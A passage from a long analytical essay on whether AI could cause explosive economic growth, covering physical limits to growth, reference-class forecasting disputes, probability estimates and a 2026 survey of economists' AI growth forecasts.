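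The arithmetic in the first two steps is right. The base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is 0.0086, and 8,200 times that is 70.5, so the economy grows by a factor of 10^70.5, or 3.3×10^70. Karnofsky counts atoms by dividing a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, which gives 5.4×10^69. Each atom would have to support about six of today's world economies.

Errors in the estimated number of atoms hardly matter. If the galaxy had ten times as many, 2% growth would use them up only 116 years later. The growth rate matters more, since the economy would reach the same size in about 5,500 years at 3% and 16,300 years at 1%. Expanding into space doesn't remove the problem. Even at the speed of light, the volume people could reach would grow only with the cube of time, so after 1,000 years it would be growing at just 0.3% a year.

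The third step is the most doubtful, because value can increase without using more matter, as when someone writes a better song. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that a single experience could in principle be worth 10^71 times the world's current annual output. But a risk-neutral person who valued it that highly would accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it, odds so low that if one person took the gamble for every atom in the galaxy, probably none would win.

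He then assumes, more generously, that the best second of someone's life is worth a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who has a whole year of such seconds. He calculates that an economy growing at 2% a year would exceed even this total in 9,150 years. He uses 3×10^8 seconds in a year, which is ten times too many, but correcting this only shortens the time to about 9,000 years.

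This is a strong reply if growth means that people get 2% more of whatever they value each year, as Karnofsky explicitly assumes. But statisticians calculate official growth by comparing each year's output with that of a nearby year and multiplying the yearly changes together. Measured output could therefore grow 10^71-fold without anyone valuing the final year's output 10^71 times as much as the first year's, so measured growth could outlast growth in real value. Karnofsky grants that he hasn't proved 2% growth impossible, and asks why anyone would expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years.

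The physicist Tom Murphy argues in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* that the economy can't keep growing once energy use stops growing. If it did, energy would become a negligible share of spending, and one person could buy the world's whole supply cheaply. He therefore expects energy's share to settle at some minimum, say 5%, and concludes that the other 95% of the economy must then stop growing too.

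A fixed share of spending on energy doesn't show that growth must end. If output doubles while the quantity of energy stays the same, energy's share can remain at 5% as long as its price doubles relative to other goods. Nobody could then buy the whole supply cheaply. Growth would still require people to get more value out of each unit of energy for ever, which may well be impossible.

### From 10,000 years to this century

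Even if growth must end within 10,000 years, it doesn't have to end soon. If it were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending this century would be about 1%.

People who think the present era is young might prefer another rule, which assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in the era's lifespan. Modern growth has lasted about 200 years, so this rule gives it a 27% chance of ending by 2100 and a 2% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. The atoms argument rules out only that 2%. The 27% comes almost entirely from the assumption about lifespans, which is questionable.

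Limits are also better evidence for a slowdown than for an acceleration, since they can stop growth but an explosion needs some other cause. Karnofsky thinks stagnation isn't the most likely outcome because growth has sped up over the long run, and he cites Roodman's extrapolation. That argument is separate from the one about limits, and it has all the problems of fitting a curve to such data. The limits don't imply collapse either. Karnofsky grants that his charts don't suggest it, and he bases the possibility on specific dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

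He compares the world to a plane accelerating down a runway, and expects it to speed up even more, stop, or do "something else weird". But world growth has not accelerated since the 1960s, and it could keep slowing gradually, without anything weird happening.

### A peak in the 1960s

Some sceptics think growth peaked in the 1960s and will keep falling. Measured at market exchange rates, world growth averaged more than 5% a year in that decade and about 3% in the 2010s. In January, the World Bank (2026) projected that the 2020s would be the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s, and it repeated this in its June report, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

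If growth keeps falling by two fifths every fifty years, it will be about 1.8% in the 2060s and 1.1% in the 2110s. Even if this continued forever, the economy would never reach twenty times its size in the 2010s, so it would never come close to using every atom in the galaxy. Growth as fast as today's would still have been brief, but it would have ended without an explosion, a collapse or a sudden stop.

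Sceptics add that this slowdown is unprecedented when measured in doublings. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and growth has slowed. In De Long's estimates, growth had always sped up over three doublings before. But one such stretch ran from about 600 BCE to 1715, and the estimates within it are too poor to show whether growth slowed for a doubling or two.

The physicist Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives a general reason to expect slowing. He thinks every natural process that seems to grow exponentially is really following an S-curve, in which growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. In its simplest form,

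g = a·(1 − y/M)

Here a is the early growth rate and M is the ceiling. While y is small, growth is nearly constant at a, so the curve looks exponential. The growth rate has halved when y reaches half the ceiling. By the time an exponential forecast is 15% too high, y has already reached 13% of the ceiling and can grow only about another sevenfold.

The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate because it can depend heavily on when the data start. Modis fits one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and that curve is already flattening. Another, fitted to data since the time of Christ, has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700.

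His forecasts from 2012 also did badly. He found that an S-curve fitted American GDP three times better than an exponential, and he expected the yearly increase in GDP to shrink from 2013 onward. Instead, GDP has grown by more than 2% a year on average since then, so the yearly increases have become larger. He expected American internet use to level off at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans are now online.

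Modis had more success with his list of major milestones in cosmic and human history. An exponential trend in the list implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps a group of advances that includes AI. This is weak evidence, since he decides what counts as a milestone. He admits that he guessed some of the original dates, and that recent events may seem more important because they are recent. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev also fits an accelerating curve, with a singularity around 2027, but he interprets that date as the point after which change begins to slow.

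The fall in growth since the 1960s has also been uneven. In Roodman's figures, which use local prices and so give more weight to countries like China, world growth was faster after 2000 than in the quarter-century before. Forecasts of decline have also failed before. In *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, Fogel (2005) recounts that many economists expected "secular stagnation", a lasting lack of growth, in America after 1945. World growth then reached the highest rates on record.

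A continued slowdown is still a reasonable forecast if people go on doing most of the work, but a much less reliable one if AI could replace them.

### Predictions of infinite output

Output can't be infinite, so curves like Roodman's, which predict infinite output, must fail at some point. This is a common objection to them, but it doesn't show when they will fail. Bacteria in a flask may double every twenty minutes while food lasts. That rule can be accurate for the first few hours, even though extending it to two days gives a mass of bacteria greater than the Earth's. Steady 2% growth also becomes impossible if extended for 8,200 years, but that doesn't make it useless for forecasting the next decade.

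Roodman quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who regard a singularity in an equation as a sign that a change of regime is approaching. Near the singularity, a factor that was safe to leave out of the model becomes important, and Roodman suggests three candidates for that factor.

The equation assumes that the economy reinvests output continuously and that the effects spread instantly. This may be accurate enough at 1% growth a year, but not at 1% an hour. If reinvestment happens in separate steps, output never becomes infinite, though it can still become enormous. The model's investment rates also don't allow for people who foresee drastic change and adjust their saving and spending. Physics also limits growth, because the economy depends on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior.

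A fixed supply of natural resources doesn't stop the explosion in Roodman's model. He gives resources an exponent of 0.1, so halving them cuts output by only 7%, and growth in technology, machines and people can easily make up for that. The result changes when production uses resources up. In one simulation, he lets the stock of resources renew itself by 0.1% a year and subtracts an amount equal to 1% of output. At first the stock grows, which brings the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. Once output exceeds a tenth of the stock, the economy uses resources faster than they renew. Output keeps accelerating until the stock plummets, and then output quickly falls to zero.

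The simulation shows that a model of accelerating growth can end in collapse instead of infinity. It's a poor forecast, because nobody in it conserves a scarce resource or looks for a substitute, and Roodman himself hopes it is unrealistic. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model to warn of collapse, drew similar criticism. According to Resources for the Future, its staff members Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker objected that the study's results were very sensitive to assumptions about highly uncertain relationships.

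### How much room is left

Murphy's energy limits would be reached much sooner than the atoms limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can get rid of only by radiating it into space. To radiate more heat, the Earth must get hotter. Scientific American reports Murphy's calculation that continued growth in energy use would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years. Within 2,500 years, people would need as much power as all the stars in the galaxy produce. The article gives the growth rate as 2% a year, but these dates fit the 2.3% in Murphy's original calculation, which makes energy use rise tenfold every century. At 2%, energy use would take about 2,800 years to match the galaxy's output.

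The table shows how much economic growth each limit would allow. The first row is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate from the previous section, and the other rows assume that energy use grows in proportion to output.

| Limit | Room above today's output | Time at 3% growth | Time at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and energy, without better efficiency | 100 times | 156 years | 18 years |
| Heat that boils the Earth's surface | 10,000 times | 312 years | 35 years |
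| The sun's entire output | 10^14 times | 1,091 years | 123 years |

Heat from energy use would cause serious trouble long before it boiled the oceans. By a rough calculation, using a hundred times more energy than we do today, if it came from fuel or nuclear fusion, would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight it captures would have warmed the Earth anyway. Greater efficiency would leave more room for growth, but Murphy thinks efficiency can perhaps only double.

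Karnofsky calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years, before it reached the atoms limit. On the table's assumptions, an economy that doubled every year would need the sun's entire output after 47 years.

A hundredfold rise leaves room for a short period of explosive growth, but perhaps not for a gradual approach to it. With Roodman's B of 0.55, output must become about 65 times as large before growth rises from 3% to 30%. If a ceiling also slows growth gradually, as in Modis's S-curve, the equation becomes

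g = s·y^B·(1 − y/M)

Growth then peaks when output reaches about 35% of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 times today's output, the peak is only about 14% a year. The ceiling would have to be more than 400 times today's output for growth to reach 30%. A sudden jump in the growth rate, which cheap AI workers might cause, would be possible with a much lower ceiling, because the economy wouldn't have to grow 65-fold first.

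## Choosing which past events to compare AI with

The fourth premise of the historical argument is that AI can properly be compared with past accelerations, not only with the last century. A forecast based on 150 years of steady growth and one based on the invention of farming both rely on past cases, but different ones. The choice of cases matters a great deal because the world economy has sped up sharply only once or twice.

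### Inside and outside views

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky urged forecasters to use everything they know about how similar cases turned out. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, which cites a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, calls this the outside view. A forecaster who takes the inside view predicts from the details of the particular case.

Kahneman had learned the difference while working on a textbook with a team. In his account in McKinsey Quarterly, he asked a teammate named Seymour how other teams with similar projects had done. Seymour estimated that 40% had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. Until then, nobody on the team had been thinking about those odds, even though Seymour knew about the other teams.

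People make the same mistake with smaller tasks. *Inside/Outside View*, a LessWrong reference page, describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so planning in detail made the forecasts worse. Students in another study finished their essays one day before the deadline on average, much later than they had expected. When asked about earlier assignments, they said they had usually finished those one day before the deadline too.

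A student has written many essays under much the same conditions, so the earlier ones are a good guide to the next. Large accelerations of the world economy are much rarer, and the known ones happened under very different conditions.

### One event, many classes

An insurer who wants to know whether a 60-year-old man will reach 80 can look at other men of 60. But the man may also smoke, run marathons and have parents who lived past 90, and each of those groups has a different survival rate. Very few people belong to all of them, so the insurer can't just use the narrowest group. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every major theory of probability faces some version of it.

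AI that could do nearly all human work would belong to several classes too. It would be a new technology, a change in how people produce things, and something enthusiasts had predicted for decades.

The label "outside view" doesn't settle which past events to compare AI with. Roodman applies it to his curve through twelve thousand years of output, and calls the forecast of 2.5% growth or less an inside view. But that forecast rests partly on two centuries of steady American growth, which is also a record of past cases. Roodman doesn't claim that forecasters should prefer his outside view, and thinks they learn most from the conflict between the two.

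### Four possible comparisons

A standard way to get a probability from a few cases is Laplace's rule of succession. If something happened in s out of n past cases, the rule puts its probability in the next case at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no cases, the rule gives a probability of one half, which is high for an event as unusual as explosive growth. The rule is still useful for comparing classes.

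Frontier growth has been steady since about 1870, and none of the roughly 150 annual figures is near 30%. For a forecast of the next 75 years, though, the record contains only two stretches of the same length, which are too few to rule out much. Since neither contained an explosion, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of one in the next 75 years, and most of that comes from the rule's starting assumption. This record is still the closest comparison if AI, like earlier machines, leaves people with much of the work. Davidson calls forecasts based on it the "standard story", including those in which growth slows a lot or rises to 4%.

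Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if it spreads through most of the economy and keeps improving. The usual examples include steam power, electricity, the internal combustion engine, the computer and the internet. Growth in the most advanced economies stayed near 2% while electricity spread, and it slowed after 1970 even though computers improved enormously. Even the jump in American productivity growth between the 1930s and 1950 was well short of tenfold.

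If none of those five technologies raised growth tenfold, Laplace's rule gives a 14% chance that the next one will. If the list had twenty technologies and none had done so, the rule would give 5%. The result also depends on what counts as a general-purpose technology. Farming spread through the whole economy and kept improving, so it arguably belongs on the list. If we add it, and credit steam power with the industrial revolution, two of six technologies eventually raised growth at least tenfold, and the rule gives 38%. Leaving farming out because it changed growth so much would mean choosing the cases by their results.

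Explosive growth looks least likely when the forecast is compared with past predictions of upheaval. The LessWrong writer taw grouped belief in an AI-driven "singularity" with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that none had ever come true. Economic examples include von Foerster's prediction of a date when population would become infinite and the claim during the dot-com boom that the old rules no longer applied. There must be hundreds of such predictions, and nearly all the famous ones were wrong.

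But this class leaves out farming and industry, because hardly anyone foresaw them. A list of failed predictions is good evidence that people are bad at predicting upheavals, but weaker evidence about how often upheavals happen.

Past overconfidence about AI provides fewer cases for comparison than people often assume. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky cites a review of the history that found excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks. This leaves one clear period of excessive forecasts about human-level AI.

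| Comparison | Number of cases | What it implies for the next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady frontier growth | 150 years, or two 75-year stretches | Growth stays near 2% |
| Farming and industry | Two, or one if industry continued an older trend | About 1% or about a third, depending on the method |
| General-purpose technologies | About five to twenty | A chance of 5% to 14%, or 38% with farming included |
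| Predictions of upheaval | Hundreds | Close to zero |

### Counting years or counting doublings

The estimate from farming and industry assumes that transitions of this size arrive at random, at a constant average rate. To work out that rate from the record, we first have to decide whether to count years or doublings of output.

Two transitions in about 12,000 years is an average of one every 6,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another in the next 75 years is 75/6,000, or about 1%.

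Hanson's figures allow the other count. In his fitted models, output doubled about nine times while hunting was the largest mode and seven and a half times while farming was. That is two transitions in about 16 doublings, or one every eight. At 3% growth, the economy doubles 3.2 times in 75 years, so we should expect 3.2/8, or 0.4, of a transition. The chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.4) = 33%

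The two calculations give different answers even when they cover the same period. Hanson's 16 doublings go back two million years, and the first calculation covers only 12,000, but Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE and contains 15.5 doublings, so both counts can use that period.

| Start of the record | Unit | Transitions | Chance in the next 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | Years | 2 in 12,000 | 1.2% |
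| 10,000 BCE | Doublings | 2 in 15.5 | 34% |
| 2 million BCE | Years | 2 in 2 million | 0.0075% |
| 2 million BCE | Doublings | 2 in 26 | 22% |

(The last row includes about ten doublings since industry began, with no further transition.)

The two counts differ so much because the economy now doubles much faster than it used to. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0, using De Long's estimates. The first took 1,000 years and the second about 600. Between 1940 and 1995 the economy doubled three times. So 75 years covered less than a tenth of a doubling in the first millennium, and covers more than three doublings now.

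Counting doublings instead of years makes the estimate much less sensitive to when the record starts, which is a clear advantage. Moving the start from 10,000 BCE to 2 million BCE divides the estimate based on years by more than 160, but lowers the estimate based on doublings by only about a third. Counting doublings also fits the idea that economic activity, rather than the passing of time, brings on transitions.

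But if a larger economy makes proportionally more attempts to find a new growth mode, we should count total output instead of doublings. By Roodman's figures, about four fifths of everything people have produced since 10,000 BCE dates from after 1950. If two transitions happened during the first fifth, several more should have followed since 1950, and none has. Counting doublings avoids this result by assuming, roughly, that a new mode becomes harder to find in proportion to everything produced so far, which nobody has shown to be true.

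*Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay written for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, makes this estimate more carefully. Because two cases provide little evidence about the average rate, the essay treats that rate as uncertain. It starts from a standard "uninformative" assumption, then accounts for the lengths of the hunting and farming eras and for the ten doublings since. This gives a 14% chance of a transition within the next two doublings, and about 20% over 75 years of 3% growth.

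That result assumes that the lengths of eras follow an exponential distribution, which makes very long eras rare. The essay also uses a Pareto distribution, which makes them much more common and lowers the chance over 75 years to about 7%. The author prefers the exponential because the Pareto gives too much weight to eras of, say, 9,000 doublings, which may be physically impossible. This is a sensible reason, but two completed eras are too few to show which distribution is right.

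Even the number of transitions is disputable, because the Industrial Revolution may have continued an older acceleration. In the LessWrong discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, one commenter cited estimates that Britain's output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and then by 2% until the early 1900s. The earlier rate was already far faster than in most farming societies, which took over a thousand years to double their output. The essay's author conceded that these figures favoured a smoother curve. If farming is the only transition, the chance based on doublings falls to about 19%. But if growth accelerated continuously, there is no reason to model it as a series of random jumps.

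A transition of this kind also needn't involve 30% growth or AI. The essay treats average growth above 10% a year as roughly equivalent to a transition, and a single year of 30% growth as a stricter condition. It gives AI a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition comes within about a hundred years, since an unforeseen technology might cause it instead.

### Davidson's argument from ignorance

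Davidson's ignorance story, which doesn't rely on any particular model of growth, is a good answer to anyone who puts the chance of another rise at practically zero. He thinks 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule one out. But the argument doesn't help much in choosing between 1% and 30%, because if we don't know what causes growth, we also don't know whether to count years or doublings. Both counts use the same two transitions and no theory of what caused them, yet one gives a chance almost thirty times the other.

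Davidson's own estimate of the probability of explosive growth by 2100, at least 10%, draws on growth models as well as the ignorance story. His colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, and put its chance at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss her estimates, and concluded that it did not. He did not endorse her numbers, however, and he also considers stagnation highly plausible.

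In a separate report, Davidson estimated when artificial general intelligence might arrive, using as little information about AI as possible. Karnofsky compares the method to predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow from only the number of times it has risen. Davidson's method counts the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build such AI.

| AI arrives by | Central estimate | Range |
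|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1–18% |
| 2060 | 13% | 3–25% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5–35% |

If such AI had a 50% chance of causing explosive growth soon after it arrived, the central estimate for 2100 would give a 10% chance of explosive growth.

Davidson also had to choose what to count. By default he starts in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, so the rest of this century is a large share of all the years of trying. If he started ten thousand years ago, it would be a tiny share. But he also measures effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, and by those measures the coming decades contain a large part of the total effort whichever start date he picks.

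### Reference class tennis

Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued since at least 2005 about whether any past events can provide the basis for an outside view of AI. In a mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that none are similar enough. He thought an outside view needs cases that are nearly independent draws from one distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. He considered anything looser an analogy, and suspected that people choose their analogies after deciding on the answer.

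Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons don't require such a strict condition. He proposed a class of forecasts, including Yudkowsky's own, in which someone insisted that nothing like the predicted event had happened before.

Hanson later made his own comparison, using the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He warned that people would find excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, partly because detailed arguments let them show off what they know. He recommended "a wary open mind" about such excuses.

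Yudkowsky answered in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". One side names a class of past events that supports a forecast, and the other names a class that supports the opposite. To show how easy this is, he proposes his own class, changes in what produces designs. It has two members, the origin of life and the start of human design after billions of years of evolution. Both times, a prediction that things would go on much as before would have been badly wrong.

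He adds that whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to say afterwards that they compared it with the right class of past events. If an AI rapidly improves itself in one place, they can compare it to the origin of life; if the whole economy speeds up, to the start of farming; and if nothing happens, they can compare the forecast to a failed prophecy.

Yudkowsky then argues that the evidence for the outside view comes from cases unlike the ones people apply it to. Researchers can show that a student's past essays predict the next one better than the student's plans do, because they have records of many essays, and the next essay is about as similar to those as they are to one another. But nobody has shown that three or four transitions, spread over hundreds of millions of years, predict the next one better than an argument about how AI works. He would rather reason about causes, even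 if the conclusions are vague.

In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation, and had written about the details at length. He described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. Forecasters near the outside end use visible features with a known record, such as growth rates, while those near the inside end rely on longer chains of reasoning about less familiar concepts. He asked how well concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improvement" had worked in earlier forecasts.

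Yudkowsky is right that the experiments with students give no special authority to a forecast from two transitions, but the method he prefers has little record of success at this kind of question. His test of similarity also doesn't clearly rule out Hanson's class, because AI might differ from industry no more than industry did from farming. But a class whose members differ that much gives little basis for predicting what AI will do.

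Some forecasters have since proposed dropping the term "outside view" and naming the specific method instead. People now use the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and even rejecting claims that sound strange. The experiments tested forecasts from many closely similar cases, so their results don't support these other methods. Critics reply that people usually make their method clear already, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough.

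Naming the specific method behind each argument helps in this debate, because calling them all "outside views" hides the different ways they can go wrong. Roodman extends a trend, Hanson argues by analogy from a few transitions, and people who dismiss explosive growth as science fiction are reacting to its strangeness.

### How much proof to demand

Karnofsky wrote his essay in response to people who said that transformative AI this century is such a wild claim that it needs very strong arguments. He defines transformative AI as AI that could automate nearly all the work needed to speed up science and technology, and he put the chance of it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He calls the demand for strong arguments a reasonable first reaction and says he had it himself.

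He suggests that people who react this way usually have a simple comparison in mind. For example, almost no start-ups become anything like Google, so a founder's claim that theirs will be the next Google starts with a low probability, and the founder needs strong evidence to raise it.

Karnofsky's own claims look least plausible when we compare this century with others. He gave this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important in history. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on whom we count as human. If the future is as long as the past, any given century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important.

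He answers that this century is plainly not typical. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people built the first programmable computers less than a hundred years ago. He also supposes a 10% chance that within 100 centuries people will found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. That gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. His own estimate for this century is still more than a hundred times higher, and he justifies the difference with arguments about AI itself.

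One reader objected that AI could bring a revolution this century without making it the most important century in history. This is right, and it makes comparing this century with others a poor test of explosive growth, which could occur more than once or turn out not to matter most. Another reader noted that sceptics often compare such forecasts to religious movements that expected the world to be swept away. A third thought the essay ignored the strongest evidence against an explosion, including the slowdown since the 1960s and the falling number of new discoveries per researcher.

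Karnofsky conceded a lot to the third reader. Based on economic trends alone, he would give a growth explosion this century perhaps a 5–10% chance, and his higher figure came mainly from studying AI. He said he had never claimed that the trends pointed to an explosion, only that they weren't strong enough evidence against one to override other evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how a starting probability and later evidence combine. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

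new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an AI system masters some difficult kind of research. If this had a 50% chance of happening by now in a world heading for a transition, and a 10% chance otherwise, the factor would be 5.

The table applies factors of 5 and 20 to three of the earlier estimates for the next 75 years.

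| Starting probability | After a factor of 5 | After a factor of 20 | Factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (counting years) | 6% | 20% | 80 |
| 7% (doublings, with very long eras common) | 27% | 60% | 13 |
| 33% (doublings, constant rate) | 71% | 91% | 2 |

People can therefore agree about what AI systems can do and still disagree about explosive growth. With the same evidence and a factor of 5, someone who counts years ends at 6% and someone who counts doublings at 71%.

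For a nearer date, the Metaculus essay gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings. Evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 6 to make them even, and the author thought the evidence from AI was far weaker than that. That judgement is several years old, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

Nobody can measure these factors, and it is easy to make them too large. Multiplying by a separate factor for each of three impressive results from the same AI system would exaggerate their weight, because the results aren't independent. Similarly, someone who counts doublings because a bigger economy produces more inventions has already used part of the theory that AI workers would speed up growth, so treating the whole theory as new evidence would count that part twice.

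According to the essay, people living before the earlier transitions would have seen no sign of them until less than half a doubling time beforehand. Half a doubling time is about 12 years at present growth rates. If the next transition gave equally little warning, today's steady world growth of near 3% would be evidence against one in the next decade or so, but very little evidence about the rest of the century.

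## What economists expect and what current figures show

Estimates based on past events put the chance of explosive growth in the next 75 years anywhere from about 1% to a third. Economists who have thought about AI expect much slower growth. Their median forecast for American growth is 2.5% a year, and it rises to only about 3.5% by mid-century if they assume AI soon overtakes people at most tasks.

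### A survey of five groups

The best evidence of what they think comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and experts earned $100 an hour. (Open Philanthropy, where Davidson wrote his report, funded the research.)

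Participants forecast average US growth for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. They first gave forecasts based on their own expectations about AI, then for each of three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030.

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
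- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

In these scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios don't specify how widely firms use AI. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

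| Median growth forecast | 2025–29, own view | 2045–49, own view | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even 2.5% is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2%. In the rapid scenario, economists typically gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for the late 2040s. A quarter of the AI experts gave a best guess of 10% or more, but no group's median was close to 30%.

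The rapid scenario comes close to meeting Davidson's condition of AI that can replace people in most jobs, so these economists do disagree with him. But they seem to picture most people staying at work, while the models that predict explosive growth assume that AI replaces nearly everyone. In that scenario, the economists expect 55% of adults to have or want a job in 2050, compared with 62% now, and generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours.

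The two forecast periods also leave out 2030 to 2044. One economist pointed out that if AI spread through the economy between 2040 and 2045, growth would probably be much lower in the five years after that. A boom in the 2030s could therefore begin and end without contradicting anyone's forecasts.

Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists who responded came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who responded were also younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region to correct for this made little difference.

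### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

People often explain the range of growth forecasts by differing expectations about AI itself. O'Neill and colleagues hold this view, as does the economist Tom Cunningham, who collected published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" and test it on their own data.

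Their method measures how much forecasts vary and divides that variation into four parts. Imagine picking an economist at random, choosing a scenario according to the probabilities, and then drawing a growth rate from that economist's range for that scenario. The result varies because each economist is uncertain about growth within a scenario, and because economists disagree with one another about it. It also varies because they are uncertain which scenario will happen, and disagree about that too. (The calculation treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one.)

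| Source of variation in economists' forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Disagreement about growth within a scenario is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about the scenarios. Most of the variation, however, comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts.

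The figure in the last row is tiny partly because economists expect rapid AI to add so little to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, that 13.3-point gap changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If rapid AI raised growth from 2.5% to 30%, the same gap would change the forecast by 3.7 points. Disagreement about how likely rapid AI is would therefore matter much more among people who thought it could cause explosive growth.

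The calculation also caps growth rates at 10% to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the result. This is reasonable for most purposes, but it makes a forecast of 30% count the same as one of 10%, which hides most of the disagreement about explosive growth.

Another problem is that two people may imagine different AI when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues accept that their method would count this difference as disagreement about economics. They think the effect is small, because participants who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

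A second survey supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its regular panel. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice as high as in the main survey. The median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5%, and in the rapid scenario it was 3.0%, slightly lower than in the main survey.

### The reasons participants gave

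In their written explanations, economists most often justified forecasts of modest growth by saying that a new technology takes decades to spread and raise productivity. One wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars, or the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has.

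The lack of a precedent for 10% growth restates the base rate, so it adds nothing for a forecaster who has already started from the historical average. It also doesn't explain what would stop growth from reaching 10%. Superforecasters relied on past growth more than any other group did.

Slow adoption is a better argument because it gives a cause for the delay, which is that firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology. It explains why economists expect little extra growth before 2030, even if AI progresses rapidly. It is less convincing for the late 2040s, because by then AI in this scenario has been able to do most tasks as cheaply as people for more than fifteen years. One economist expected AI to spread faster than electricity did, since firms can rent it over the internet.

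The same economist thought that the gains would mostly be over by 2050, leaving the economy larger but growing at about its usual rate. This argument for low long-run growth assumes that AI gives the economy a one-time lift. In models of explosive growth, AI speeds up research and adds workers year after year. Few of the published explanations include a reason why that feedback would fail.

The demographic argument is also weak in this scenario. An ageing population can easily take a few tenths of a percentage point off growth, but ageing matters less if machines can do most of the missing workers' jobs.

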